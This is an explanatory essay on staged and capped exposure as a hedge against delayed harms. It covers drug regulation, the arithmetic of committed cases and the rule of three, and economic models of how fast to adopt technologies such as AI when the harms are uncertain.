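# Staged and restricted exposure as a hedge against harms that appear late

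## Harm that appears after the test ends, and the idea of exposing few people first

Some harms of a new medicine or technology appear only months or years after first use. In staged exposure, a regulator or company hedges against such harms by letting a small number of people use the product first, continuing to monitor them, and widening access in steps as long-run results arrive. Medicine has long used this kind of caution in clinical trials, provisional approvals and programmes that restrict who may prescribe a drug. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do something similar by opening a new system to a limited group before the general public.

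A test of length T gives no direct evidence about harm that takes longer than T to appear. Suppose a drug does damage that takes three years to show, and a trial follows patients for one year. The trial can be large and well run and still find nothing. If the regulator approves the drug when the trial ends, it will be sold for two years before even the earliest participant could fall ill, and everyone who starts taking it in that time takes on the same risk. Animal studies, related drugs or an early change in a blood test may provide indirect evidence, but someone has to think to look for it and know what it means. Natalizumab (brand name Tysabri), a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a well-known example of late harm. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2004 on one-year results. The FDA's *Suspended Marketing of Tysabri (natalizumab)*, a public advisory of February 2005,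 reported a rare and often fatal brain disease in two patients who had taken the drug for more than two years.

Tests that short are normal. Since 1995 regulators have worked from a guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug testing. Under the guideline, a drug meant for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening should have at least 1,000 people exposed in total, with six months of data on 300 and one year of data on 100. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, note that the guideline includes no calculation to support these thresholds. They reviewed the public assessment reports of 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. Among medicines for chronic use, 113 of the 154 outside the rare-disease category met the one-year standard,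 compared with 7 of the 101 for rare diseases ("orphan" medicines). Some of the shortfall may reflect gaps in the reports, which gave no one-year figure for 23 medicines in the first group and 29 in the second. The median number of people studied before approval also fell, from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 on. Even a drug that fully meets the guideline may reach the market after only 100 people have been observed for a year and nobody for two.

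Safety problems often emerge after a drug is approved. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 later drew a safety action, usually a new warning, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. In the systematic review *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the median time from launch to the first published report of an adverse reaction was four years for medicines launched after 1960 that regulators or companies later withdrew.

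These intervals do not necessarily measure how slowly the harm itself develops. A trial of 1,700 people would also miss a reaction that affects one user in 20,000 within a week of the first dose, and that reaction would come to light years later. A larger trial could catch it, but a one-year trial of any size would miss damage that takes three years to show.

### The terms

Latency is the time between a person's first exposure and when the harm becomes visible. Exposure means use of the product or, for a technology that acts without a user, its deployment. Follow-up is how long observers watch an exposed person for harm. A trial detects a late harm in a person only if that person's follow-up is longer than the latency. Someone who joins a two-year trial halfway through contributes only one year of follow-up.

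The total observation time doesn't show whether a test ran long enough to detect late harms. Following 1,200 people for a month and following 100 people for a year both give 1,200 person-months, and the two are roughly equivalent for detecting a common, fast reaction. But the larger group provides no information about a harm that takes ten months to appear.

An exposure cap limits how many people or deployments are exposed at once. Staged exposure means raising that cap in steps, with each step depending on data from the earlier ones. The steps are of little use without a leading cohort, a small group whose exposure is well ahead of everyone else's, so that late harm appears there first. A leading cohort can form without being planned. For example, both natalizumab patients in the FDA advisory were in a long-term trial and had been on the drug since before it went on sale.

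### What a regulator can limit or require

To guard against a harm that nobody has yet seen, a regulator can limit how many people use the product, who uses it and where, and how long each person uses it, and can specify what data the company must collect.

These measures limit harm in different ways. A cap on the number of people exposed limits the total damage, whatever the harm turns out to be. Rules about who can receive a drug and where can reserve it for patients with the most to gain, or for hospitals able to spot trouble, but they keep numbers down only if the eligible group is small. A limit on duration helps when damage builds up with continued use, but not when a single dose causes it. Data collection doesn't itself protect people already exposed, but it shortens the time before somebody notices the harm, which helps those who have not started the drug and those who can still stop.

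Existing legal instruments use these four to different extents. Conditional approval permits the sale of a medicine on incomplete data and requires the rest to be supplied later, so it controls data. Restricted distribution limits supply to certified prescribers, pharmacies or sites. It controls who receives the medicine and where, and often also provides data through a register of every patient. Adaptive licensing is a proposal to approve a medicine first for a narrow group and then widen or narrow the licence as results come in. It would control who receives the medicine, what data are collected and, through the size of the group, how many people are exposed. Early-phase trials control all four, because the protocol fixes the number of participants, their eligibility, the length of treatment and the observations.

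Conditional approval is the easiest of these to mistake for a cap, but it doesn't limit how many patients may receive the drug. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation* defines the EU version of that name as approval for an unmet medical need on less comprehensive data than normal. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) requires the company to complete or start studies to a timetable (the "specific obligations"), apply each year for renewal with an interim report on those studies, file safety reports at least every six months, and state in the product information that the approval is conditional. The regulation does confine conditional approval to serious diseases, rare diseases and public health emergencies, which keeps numbers low for rare diseases, though an emergency can involve a whole population.

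The test for granting conditional approval also favours access. Under the European Commission rules, the benefit of having the medicine available at once must outweigh the risk from the missing data. If it does, the law has no intermediate option of selling to only a few people, so conditional approval alone does not limit use. The safety record is also smaller than usual. Bouwman and colleagues found a median of 487 people studied before a conditional approval, against 1,349 before a standard one.

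US accelerated approval has the same gap. Natalizumab reached the market this way with two-year studies still due. Four months later, about 7,000 patients had received at least one dose, and far fewer had taken it for more than two years, according to *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (2014), a set of slides by the FDA official Robert Temple.

The EU has just reformed its medicines law. According to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from a European paediatric research body, the new regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028. The record of conditional approval to date was therefore built under the older rules.

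Restricted distribution has no numerical cap either. In the United States it usually takes the form of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section, the FDA must consider the estimated size of the population likely to use a drug when deciding whether a REMS is necessary. The FDA can then require training or certification for prescribers, certification for pharmacies, dispensing only in settings such as hospitals, proof of safe-use conditions such as a laboratory result, monitoring of each patient, and enrolment in a register, but none of these restrictions caps the number of patients. The same section requires that the restrictions not be "unduly burdensome on patient access".

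Adaptive licensing comes closest to staged exposure as a general policy for medicines on sale. Its proponents contrast it with the all-or-nothing licensing decision, when, according to *Adaptive licensing* (2012), an experimental therapy is presumed to become a fully vetted one. Even adaptive licensing limits exposure by defining which patients are eligible rather than by capping how many receive the medicine.

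### Managing a known risk and hedging an unknown one

Restricted distribution and staged exposure can look alike, since both can involve few prescribers, a register and regular check-ups. But restricted distribution addresses a harm that has already been found, while staged exposure is a hedge against harms that are not yet known. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about REMS*, a REMS is meant to reduce "a particular serious adverse event". The U.S. Code allows the heavier restrictions only for a specific serious risk that the drug's labelling already lists.

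If doctors know that a drug can damage the liver, they can test liver function, exclude patients whose livers are already weak, and stop treatment when the results worsen. Someone hedging against an unknown harm does not know what to test for or who is most vulnerable. They can only expose fewer people, follow them for longer, and monitor them broadly enough to catch something nobody predicted. A restricted distribution programme's good record against its listed risk is therefore only indirect evidence for the hedge. It may show that a register can keep track of patients for years, but it cannot show that the register would have caught a harm it was not designed to look for.

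Early cases can reveal what kind of harm a drug causes without showing how common that harm will become. When the FDA considered natalizumab's return to the market, the agency already knew which disease to fear. But all the cases had occurred after more than two years of treatment, and hardly anyone had taken the drug for much longer, so, as Temple explains, the agency could not tell whether the rate would climb with longer treatment.

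Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015), in *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, distinguish inherent risk from realised risk. Inherent risk is the likelihood that a drug harms a patient in a given setting, whether or not anyone knows about it. Realised risk is the number of patients it actually harms. Capping the number of people who take a drug lowers realised risk but doesn't change inherent risk. As an illustration, they say doctors needed around 10,000 cases worldwide to connect thalidomide with limb defects in babies, and three to connect natalizumab with the brain disease. They call the cases anecdotal, and the contrast is better evidence about vigilance than about caps, since natalizumab had no cap when the first cases appeared. Both harms were also very rare without the drugs, which makes a few cases easier to notice.

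### The same gap in AI

Users may rely for years on an AI system that its developer tested for only some weeks. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that acceptable answers in a test do not establish that sustained use is safe. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, yet over many sessions the assistant may make other explanations harder to consider. They do not assume that repeated use is harmful, but they ask developers to state what their safety evidence covers, including the follow-up periods. They answer the objection that long studies would delay useful products by proposing that the evidence scale with the system's role, so that a tool for one isolated task needs less than a permanent personal adviser.

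Mathematical proof can leave a gap of the same shape. A proof that a control system keeps a machine within safe limits for 1,000 hours is silent about hour 1,001. The verified horizon is the length of time over which a proof or test shows an AI system to be safe, and deployment often continues past it. Staged deployment, which means releasing a system to a limited group first and widening access in steps, is the obvious counterpart to staged exposure in medicine. Whether it can do the same job depends on how far it meets the conditions that the hedge needs anywhere:

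1. Somebody can count exposure and hold it under a cap. This is feasible for an infusion that only registered clinics give. It is much harder for a drug that any doctor may prescribe for any purpose, and Eichler and colleagues name the US tolerance of such "off-label" prescribing as an obstacle to adaptive licensing.

2. The harm shows in the exposed group. The people under observation have to be susceptible to it, and there have to be enough of them to contain a case. A small group that is healthier or more expert than later users may stay well and mislead everyone. A harm that arises only when very many people use a product together will not appear in a small group at all.

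3. Observers keep looking for longer than the latency, and can recognise what they see. Eichler and colleagues concede that a modest increase in something already common, such as heart attacks among diabetics, is still hard to detect.

4. Expansion can stop. The results have to arrive before the next step and somebody must be able and willing to act on them. For the withdrawn medicines launched after 1960, the median time from launch to first withdrawal was ten years, against four to the first report of an adverse reaction.

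## How many people are exposed before a delayed harm shows

Suppose a new product harms a fixed share p of the people who start using it, the harm always takes time L to become visible, and the number of users keeps growing. A short calculation gives the number of people who have started using the product by the time the first case appears, and how many of them will fall ill.

1. Let N(t) be the number of people who have started using the product by time t. If N grows at a steady rate g, then N(t) = N(0)·e^(gt).
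2. On average there is one victim in every 1/p users. The first person whom the product will harm therefore starts at about the time when N reaches 1/p.
3. That person seems well for a further time L. During the wait the number of users grows by a factor of e^(gL), so about (1/p)·e^(gL) people have started when the first case appears.
4. A share p of those people will fall ill. Multiplying by p leaves about e^(gL) cases.

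The committed cases are the people who have already had a harmful exposure when the first case appears. Only that first case is visible, and stopping sales that day comes too late for the others.

If the number of users doubles every six months and the latency is three years, the number doubles six times during the latency, so e^(gL) is 2^6, or 64. For a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000, about 64,000 people have started by the time the first case appears. There are then 64 committed cases, 63 of which have not yet appeared.

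The number of committed cases depends only on how many doublings fit into the latency, not on the share p. A harm that strikes 1 in 100,000 takes longer to reach its first victim, and 6.4 million people will have started by the time that victim falls ill, but the number of committed cases is again 64.

| Users double every | Committed cases, latency 1 year | Latency 2 years | Latency 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
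| 3 months | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
| 6 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |

The number of committed cases also depends on luck, because 1/p is only an average. In the example with 64 cases, there is an even chance that the first victim is among the first 693 users, which would mean about 45 committed cases or fewer. There is a one-in-twenty chance that nearly 3,000 or more people start before the first victim does, which would mean about 190 committed cases or more.

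The three-year latency is an assumption. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of four years from launch to the first report of a reaction, for medicines launched after 1960. This is only a loose check on the assumption, because a reaction can develop quickly and still be noticed late.

### What a cap changes

If a regulator lets C people start and then waits for the whole latency before letting in anyone else, the expected number of cases is p times C. With a cap of 3,000 and a harm that affects 1 in 1,000, the expected number is three instead of 64, and the chance of more than six cases is about 3%.

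The cap works only if it counts everyone who ever starts the drug. If each patient takes it for six months and a new patient then takes their place, a cap of 3,000 at any one time lets 18,000 people start within three years. If a single dose is enough to cause the harm, that means 18 committed cases.

A low cap protects more people but makes the harm harder to see. If each user has probability p of being harmed, the chance of seeing at least one case among C users is 1−(1−p)^C. For a harm of 1 in 1,000, this chance is 39% with 500 users and 95% with 3,000. Bouwman and colleagues found a median of 1,787 people in studies before EU approval for ordinary medicines and 333 for rare-disease medicines. Those numbers would give chances of 83% and 28%, but only if observers had followed every participant for longer than the harm's latency.

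A cap of 500 will therefore probably end with no cases, and the result depends on what the regulator does next. Suppose it lifts the cap altogether, and the number of users doubles every six months from 500. On average, another 1,000 people start before the first victim does. When that person falls ill three years later, there are 96,000 users and more than 90 committed cases. This is worse than having no cap, because growth resumed from a larger base. The table below averages over outcomes where the capped group reveals the harm and outcomes where it does not. It assumes that the cap fills at once, the regulator stops everything at the first case, and it lifts the cap completely if the latency period passes without one.

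| Cap | Chance that the capped group shows a case | Expected cases in the capped group | Expected total when the first case appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 64 |
| 500 | 39% | 0.5 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 48 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 3 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 5 | 8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 10 |

A cap of 500 prevents only about six cases on average if the regulator treats three years without a reported case as proof of safety. The lowest total number of cases, about seven, comes with a cap of roughly 6,000. Raising the cap further adds cases and hardly improves the chance of detecting the harm.

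However, nobody knows p in advance, and the best cap for a harm of 1 in 1,000 is a poor one for a common harm. If the product harms 1 user in 50, unrestricted growth would lead to the first visible case at about 3,200 users, with 64 committed cases. A cap of 3,000, filled at once, would mean 60 cases, barely fewer. A cap of 500 would mean 10, and the harm would almost certainly show. Caps are therefore raised in steps, because a small first group limits the damage from common harms and a larger group can later reveal rarer ones.

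Each step lasts at least as long as the latency, so two steps with a three-year latency take at least six years. The people kept waiting also lose whatever good the product would have done them. During a three-year hold at 3,000 users, unrestricted doubling every six months would have brought the number to 192,000.

### The rule of three

When the waiting period ends without a case, the regulator needs to know how common the harm could still be. The usual answer is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk at about 3/n when none of n people has had the event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, derive it from the detection formula by finding the highest risk, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no events in n people. This means solving (1−p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms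 gives n·ln(1−p) = −2.996. Since ln(1−p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. The approximation is good even for small groups; with 20 people it gives 15%, against an exact 14%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many people a regulator needs to follow. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people, the regulator must follow about 3,000 people, which is where the cap of 3,000 comes from.

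Eypasch and colleagues credit the rule to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983 under the title "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" But Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, say its origin is unknown and date its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons who reported no serious complications from keyhole operations. They took published series of appendix and gall bladder removals, none of which reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series, so a surgeon with no such injuries in a small series could not rule out a risk that no patient would accept.

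The rule also explains a figure in the international guideline on trial size, ICH's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1994). Bouwman and colleagues found no calculation behind the guideline's thresholds, but it does give a reason for following 100 people for a year. If none of them has a serious reaction, there is "reasonable assurance" that the true one-year incidence is no more than 3%, which is 3/100.

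Treating the 3/n upper limit as the best estimate causes trouble. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (*The American Statistician*, 2002) warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when it is used in a later forecast or decision. Suppose 3,000 people have passed the latency without a case and a regulator is considering exposing 300,000 more. Using the upper limit of 1 in 1,000, the regulator would expect 300 cases. The simplest Bayesian calculation, which starts by treating every possible risk as equally likely and then updates on the 3,000, gives about 100. The article recommends starting from what is known, such as the record of similar products, and using the whole range of remaining uncertainty. This is sound advice when there is a relevant record, but it is hard to say which record is relevant to a harm that nobody has imagined.

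In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a clean result should change anyone's mind in safety tests of AI models, where a test prompt takes the place of a patient. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts with one that does so once in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is very weak evidence against it. Such a test would miss a harm of 1 in 1,000 in 59% of cases. With 3,000 independent trials, the same formula gives a factor of about 0.22. Seeing no harm in a group of 3,000 is therefore real evidence against the higher rate, but someone who strongly suspected that rate beforehand should still have some suspicion.

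### Why more people cannot replace elapsed time

Regulators and companies often measure safety data in person-years, the sum of the time each person was observed. FDA slides from 2024, for example, show how large a rise in risk a company can rule out with a given number of person-years. Following 12,000 people for one month and following 500 people for two years both give 1,000 person-years.

As with the person-months discussed earlier, the total doesn't show how long each person was followed. If the latency is 18 months, the n in the rule of three is 500 for the smaller group and zero for the larger. Following twelve million people for a month would also give an n of zero and no information about the second year.

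A total in person-years doesn't show how long each patient was followed. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a development programme that followed 6,000 patients for six months, or 3,000 person-years, and saw no liver failure. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally occurs at 1 per 100,000 person-years, they point out, the programme has excluded only rates more than 100 times the normal one. The limit also covers only the first six months of treatment. Hammad and colleagues don't use the example to make that point, but they separately list short follow-up among the reasons a trial may find no events.

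Faster recruitment shortens only the time until enough people have started. Whether a company enrolled 3,000 people in a day or over a year, it would have to wait three years after the last person joined to have data on the third year of use for all of them.

A statistical guarantee based on the number of tests has the same limitation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a developer runs an AI system on tasks drawn at random from its expected use and records each new kind of failure. After every session, the method gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind not seen before. The developer can check the limit as often as it likes and release the system once the limit is low enough, without weakening the guarantee. However, the guarantee covers only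 one more session like those in the test. If a failure emerges only after a person has used the system for a year, one-hour test sessions cannot reveal it, and adding sessions will lower the limit without making that failure any less likely.

### Limits on duration and the leading cohort

Some harms depend on how long a person uses the product, rather than on a single exposure as assumed so far. The risk from natalizumab, for example, turned out to rise with time on treatment. Suppose a drug harms 1 in 1,000 of the people who take it for more than two years and nobody who stops sooner. A regulator that makes everyone stop after one year prevents every case, but patients who need longer treatment go without it. The regulator also never sees a case, whether there are 3,000 users or three million, so it cannot tell whether the limit is necessary or the drug is safe to take for life.

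Some people have to take the drug for longer than the limit before anyone can find out whether longer use causes harm. Suppose 3,000 people start the drug a year before everyone else and continue without a time limit. If the harm appears after two years of use, it will appear in this cohort while everyone else has taken the drug for at most one year and can still stop. The expected number of cases is three, regardless of how many other people are taking the drug. If the cohort completes its third year without a case, the regulator can let the others take the drug for up to two years. Their limit rises as the cohort's time on the drug increases, but always stays below it.

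How long the lead must be depends on when the damage becomes irreversible. Suppose a drug does its damage in the first six months of use, but the damage becomes visible only at two years. With a lead of one year, the other users could have been taking the drug for up to a year when the first case appears, and for many of them stopping would no longer help. The lead would have to be at least 18 months, plus the time doctors need to recognise the case and the regulator needs to act.

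Unrestricted growth also produces a very small group of early users, but nobody chose them or arranged to keep track of them. When the number of users doubles every six months, half of all users started within the last six months, and only 1 in 64 started more than three years ago.

The ICH guideline calls for ordinary drug trials to include a small leading cohort of 100 patients who take the drug for a year, because some serious reactions may occur only after six months. It says the choice of number is largely a matter of judgement. A group of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 people, and the guideline says trials are not expected to characterise reactions rarer than 1 in 1,000.

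Members of a leading cohort take a risk that mostly benefits other people, so their consent has to cover more than the usual list of side effects. They need to know that nobody has used the product for longer than they have, that they may be helping to look for a harm nobody has identified yet, and that other people's access will depend on what happens to the cohort. They must also be free to leave, which makes it harder to keep the cohort complete.

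### What the arithmetic assumes

The formulas assume that each person's harm is independent of everyone else's. But cases cluster, for example when one factory batch is contaminated or one clinic gives the wrong dose. Clustering leaves the average number of cases unchanged but raises the chance that a group of a given size shows none. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of people by 1+(m−1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If 3,000 patients attend clinics in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 880 independent patients, and the chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-1,000 harm falls from 95% to roughly 59%. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation. Independence is an even stronger assumption for copies of the same AI model, because they can share a fault.

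The formulas also assume that somebody recognises the first case immediately. A single case is enough only if the illness is almost unknown without the product. If doctors need three cases to make the connection, and uptake doubles every six months, about 192,000 people will have started by then and there will be 192 committed cases. A capped group of 3,000 has only a 58% chance of containing at least three cases, and bringing the chance back to 95% would take about 6,300 people. If the illness is common, doctors may never connect it to the product. For example, if 1 person in 100 would have a heart attack within three years anyway, about 30 would be expected in a group of 3,000, and three more would look like chance. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 methods paper, advises readers of a report of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how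 many people they studied and for how long.

Slow reporting has the same effect as a longer latency. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2015) estimates how much sooner statistical screening would have detected certain reactions if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days. By one measure, a previously unknown reaction would have been detected 9–11 months after the drug's release instead of 18–20. In the running example, a nine-month delay allows one and a half doublings, which raises 64 committed cases to about 180. If the total number of people who ever start is capped, the same delay adds no new users, although people already taking the product may continue for longer than they should.

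Finally, the formulas assume that everyone who started is still under observation when the latency ends. If 10% of a group of 3,000 leave each year, about 2,190 remain after three years, and the chance of seeing a harm of 1 in 1,000 is 89%. To keep it at 95%, the company would have to enrol about 4,100 people. The expected number of cases would then rise to four, one of them among the people who had left. This calculation also assumes that people leave for reasons unrelated to the harm, but Hammad and colleagues warn that dropout can depend on the outcome being studied. If the patients who stop attending are the ones who have begun to feel ill, the company could miss every case even though only a few people left.

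## Economic models of how fast to expand when harm is uncertain

The calculations so far count the people a late harm would reach but give little weight to the product's benefits in the meantime. Economists have built models that weigh both to find how fast a well-meaning planner should expand use. The answers range from decades of delay to immediate full use, and much of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about learning. Information can come from the passage of time at a fixed scale of use, which is called learning by waiting, or from using the technology more widely, which is called learning by doing.

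### The value of keeping a choice open

The case for delaying an irreversible choice goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered a natural area that people can develop but never restore. Suppose that building in a valley brings a gain of 5 in the first period. In the second period, the development will be worth either 20 (with 60% probability) or −20 (with 40%), an average of 4, so building now is worth 9. A planner who expects to learn nothing would get only 4 by waiting, and so builds. But if the planner will find out the second-period value before deciding again, waiting is worth 12, because the planner then builds only in the good case (60% of 20). The chance to learn adds 8 to the value of waiting, and this gain is called the quasi-option value. Building now can still be better if the first-period gain is large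 enough. With a gain of 10, for example, it would be worth 14, compared with 12 for waiting.

An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A delay that brings no information only postpones the benefits.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the planner does. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) describes other economists' work that dropped this assumption. If only development can reveal its own effects, a planner who preserves everything learns nothing, so developing at least a small part is worthwhile. In the extreme case, where any development gives full information, the planner either develops everything at once or develops the smallest possible piece and waits. Attanasi and Montesano think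 developing more usually reveals more. Felling only a few trees, for example, reveals little about whether a species will die out. In their model, the planner often chooses to develop part of the area.

### When knowledge comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to technologies such as generative AI. In its model, the economy has many sectors, and each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and nobody knows at the start whether it will. If a disaster is coming, its chance of striking is the same every year until it strikes. When it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

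Each year without a disaster therefore makes the planner more confident that none is coming. If μ is the current probability of an eventual disaster and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming, μ falls at the rate λμ(1−μ) until one arrives. In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20% and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After ten years without a disaster, μ is about 13%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

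A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is the chance of a disaster striking now, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times the lasting damage from being stuck. Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would do. The safest switch first, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology's output advantage over the old one grows. Adoption is usually convex, slow at first and faster later. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so each halving of μ roughly doubles the damage the planner can accept in the next sector.

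In the example, the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. A disaster would cost a sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the formula, no sector adopts the new technology for the first 18 years, then about 3% of sectors have adopted it by year 20, 29% by year 30 and 78% by year 40.

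If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, and because a fast-growing technology yields so much in the distant future that a few years of delay lose little by comparison. This holds only where the damage would exceed the technology's output; where the damage is smaller, faster growth speeds adoption up.

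Private firms would adopt the technology sooner than the planner wants, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax on use in each sector would correct this, though a regulator would need detailed information to set it. A simpler alternative is a regulatory sandbox, which in their model lets the less dangerous sectors adopt it freely and bars the rest until a set date.

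All of this depends on the planner learning equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption partly as a simplification and partly because people can recognise many misuses before use is widespread. The second reason is sound for a misuse that researchers can try out in a laboratory. But in the example, society grows steadily more confident during 18 years in which no sector uses the technology. During that time, nobody could discover a harm that takes three years to appear in a user, because the three years start only when somebody is exposed.

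### When knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes learning by doing instead and often reaches the opposite conclusion. The model has two periods, and in each a planner chooses a level of use between 0 (none) and 1 (full). Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. The planner values the second period at a fraction δ of the first. If the technology is harmful, the planner receives a warning before the second period with probability x, the level of use in the first period, so wider use makes a warning more likely. If the technology is safe, no warning comes. The absence of a warning therefore lowers the probability that the technology is harmful from μ to μ(1−x)/(1−μx).

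Suppose that the planner can undo adoption, and that the benefit exceeds the expected damage, so b is greater than μd. After a warning the planner stops. Without one, the planner goes to full use. The expected total is

x(b−μd) + δ(b−μd) + δμx(d−b).

The first term is the expected gain in the first period. The second is what full use would bring in the second period if the planner ignored any warning. The last is the loss of d−b that a warning prevents with probability μx. Full use from the start is best because wider use increases both the expected first-period gain and the chance of a warning.

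Full use can be worthwhile even when b is less than μd, because the planner learns from the first period whether to continue. The expected loss in that period is worth accepting if μ is below (1+δ)b/(d+δb). (The 2024 draft prints d−δb in the denominator, but solving its own inequality gives d+δb.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 39%, compared with 25% for a planner who cannot learn.

Now suppose that adoption is irreversible. After a warning, the level x stays in use and causes a further loss of d−b per unit. The expected total becomes

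(x+δ)(b−μd) + δμx(1−x)(d−b).

The product x(1−x) appears because a warning requires some use, but is valuable only for the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. The derivative with respect to x is (b−μd) + δμ(1−2x)(d−b). Setting it to zero gives

x = 1/2 + (b−μd)/(2δμ(d−b)),

when that lies between 0 and 1. (The draft prints a different numerator, which does not maximise its own objective.)

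For example, if b = 1, d = 4, δ = 0.9 and μ = 20%, then b−μd is 0.2 and δμ(d−b) is 0.54, so the best x is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 0.69. The expected total is 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full use at once and 0.18 for no use in the first period. Without the prospect of a warning, this planner would choose full use at once, so in this example the chance to learn is a reason for caution.

The chance to learn can give a pessimistic planner a reason to start. At μ = 28%, the expected damage is 1.12, which is more than the benefit, so a planner who could not learn would adopt nothing. With learning, the best x is 0.42, although the expected total is only 0.03. Once μ passes about 29%, the planner should adopt nothing even with learning.

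Gans also puts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption, which he calls lab learning, into the two-period model. A warning then comes with a fixed probability, whatever the level of adoption x. The prospect of learning gives no reason to go faster or slower if adoption is reversible, but it gives an optimistic planner a reason to hold back if adoption is irreversible. Gans (2025), the version published in *Economic Policy*, still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption.

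In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans argued for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. But Gans's formal model gives little support for small experiments, because using a technology at 1% of full scale brings only a 1% chance of a warning.

### How much a small group can teach

For harm to individual users, however, the chance of seeing a case depends on how many people are exposed. A group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including a case of a 1-in-1,000 harm, whether the eventual market is 300,000 people or 300 million. Suppose the market in the irreversible example is 300,000, so that 3,000 people are 1% of it, and the group is observed long enough for the harm to appear. Starting with that 1% gives an expected total of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for full use at once. If adoption is reversible,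 full use at once is still better, at 0.92 compared with 0.70.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a model, first circulated in 2023, in which a developer can release an AI system to everyone or begin with a beta test on a limited number of users. The chance that n testers produce useful information is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that makes useful information certain and α is less than 1. Each additional tester therefore adds less to the chance than the one before. If α is 0.5, a quarter of κ gives a 50% chance.

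If the benefit exceeds the expected harm, the planner releases the system to everyone. Otherwise the planner runs a test and chooses the number of testers by comparing the future gain from an informed decision with the expected harm from one more tester now. The best number never exceeds κ, because testers beyond κ would add harm but no information.

Much of the analysis concerns how to make a developer run the right test. The developer in the model bears only a small part of the harm to others and is more optimistic about that harm than society is. A tax charged after harm occurs fails because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. A tax charged in advance would have to depend on the developer's beliefs, and the developer could lower it by pretending to be more worried. A direct limit on the number of testers avoids both problems. The regulator sets the limit, sees the results, and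 then approves wider release or orders withdrawal.

In the model this produces the best possible outcome, but only as judged by the planner's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is correct, the cap delays a good product. Guerreiro and colleagues also point out that companies sometimes limit a release by choice, as the AI company Anthropic did in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its restricted release of a model.

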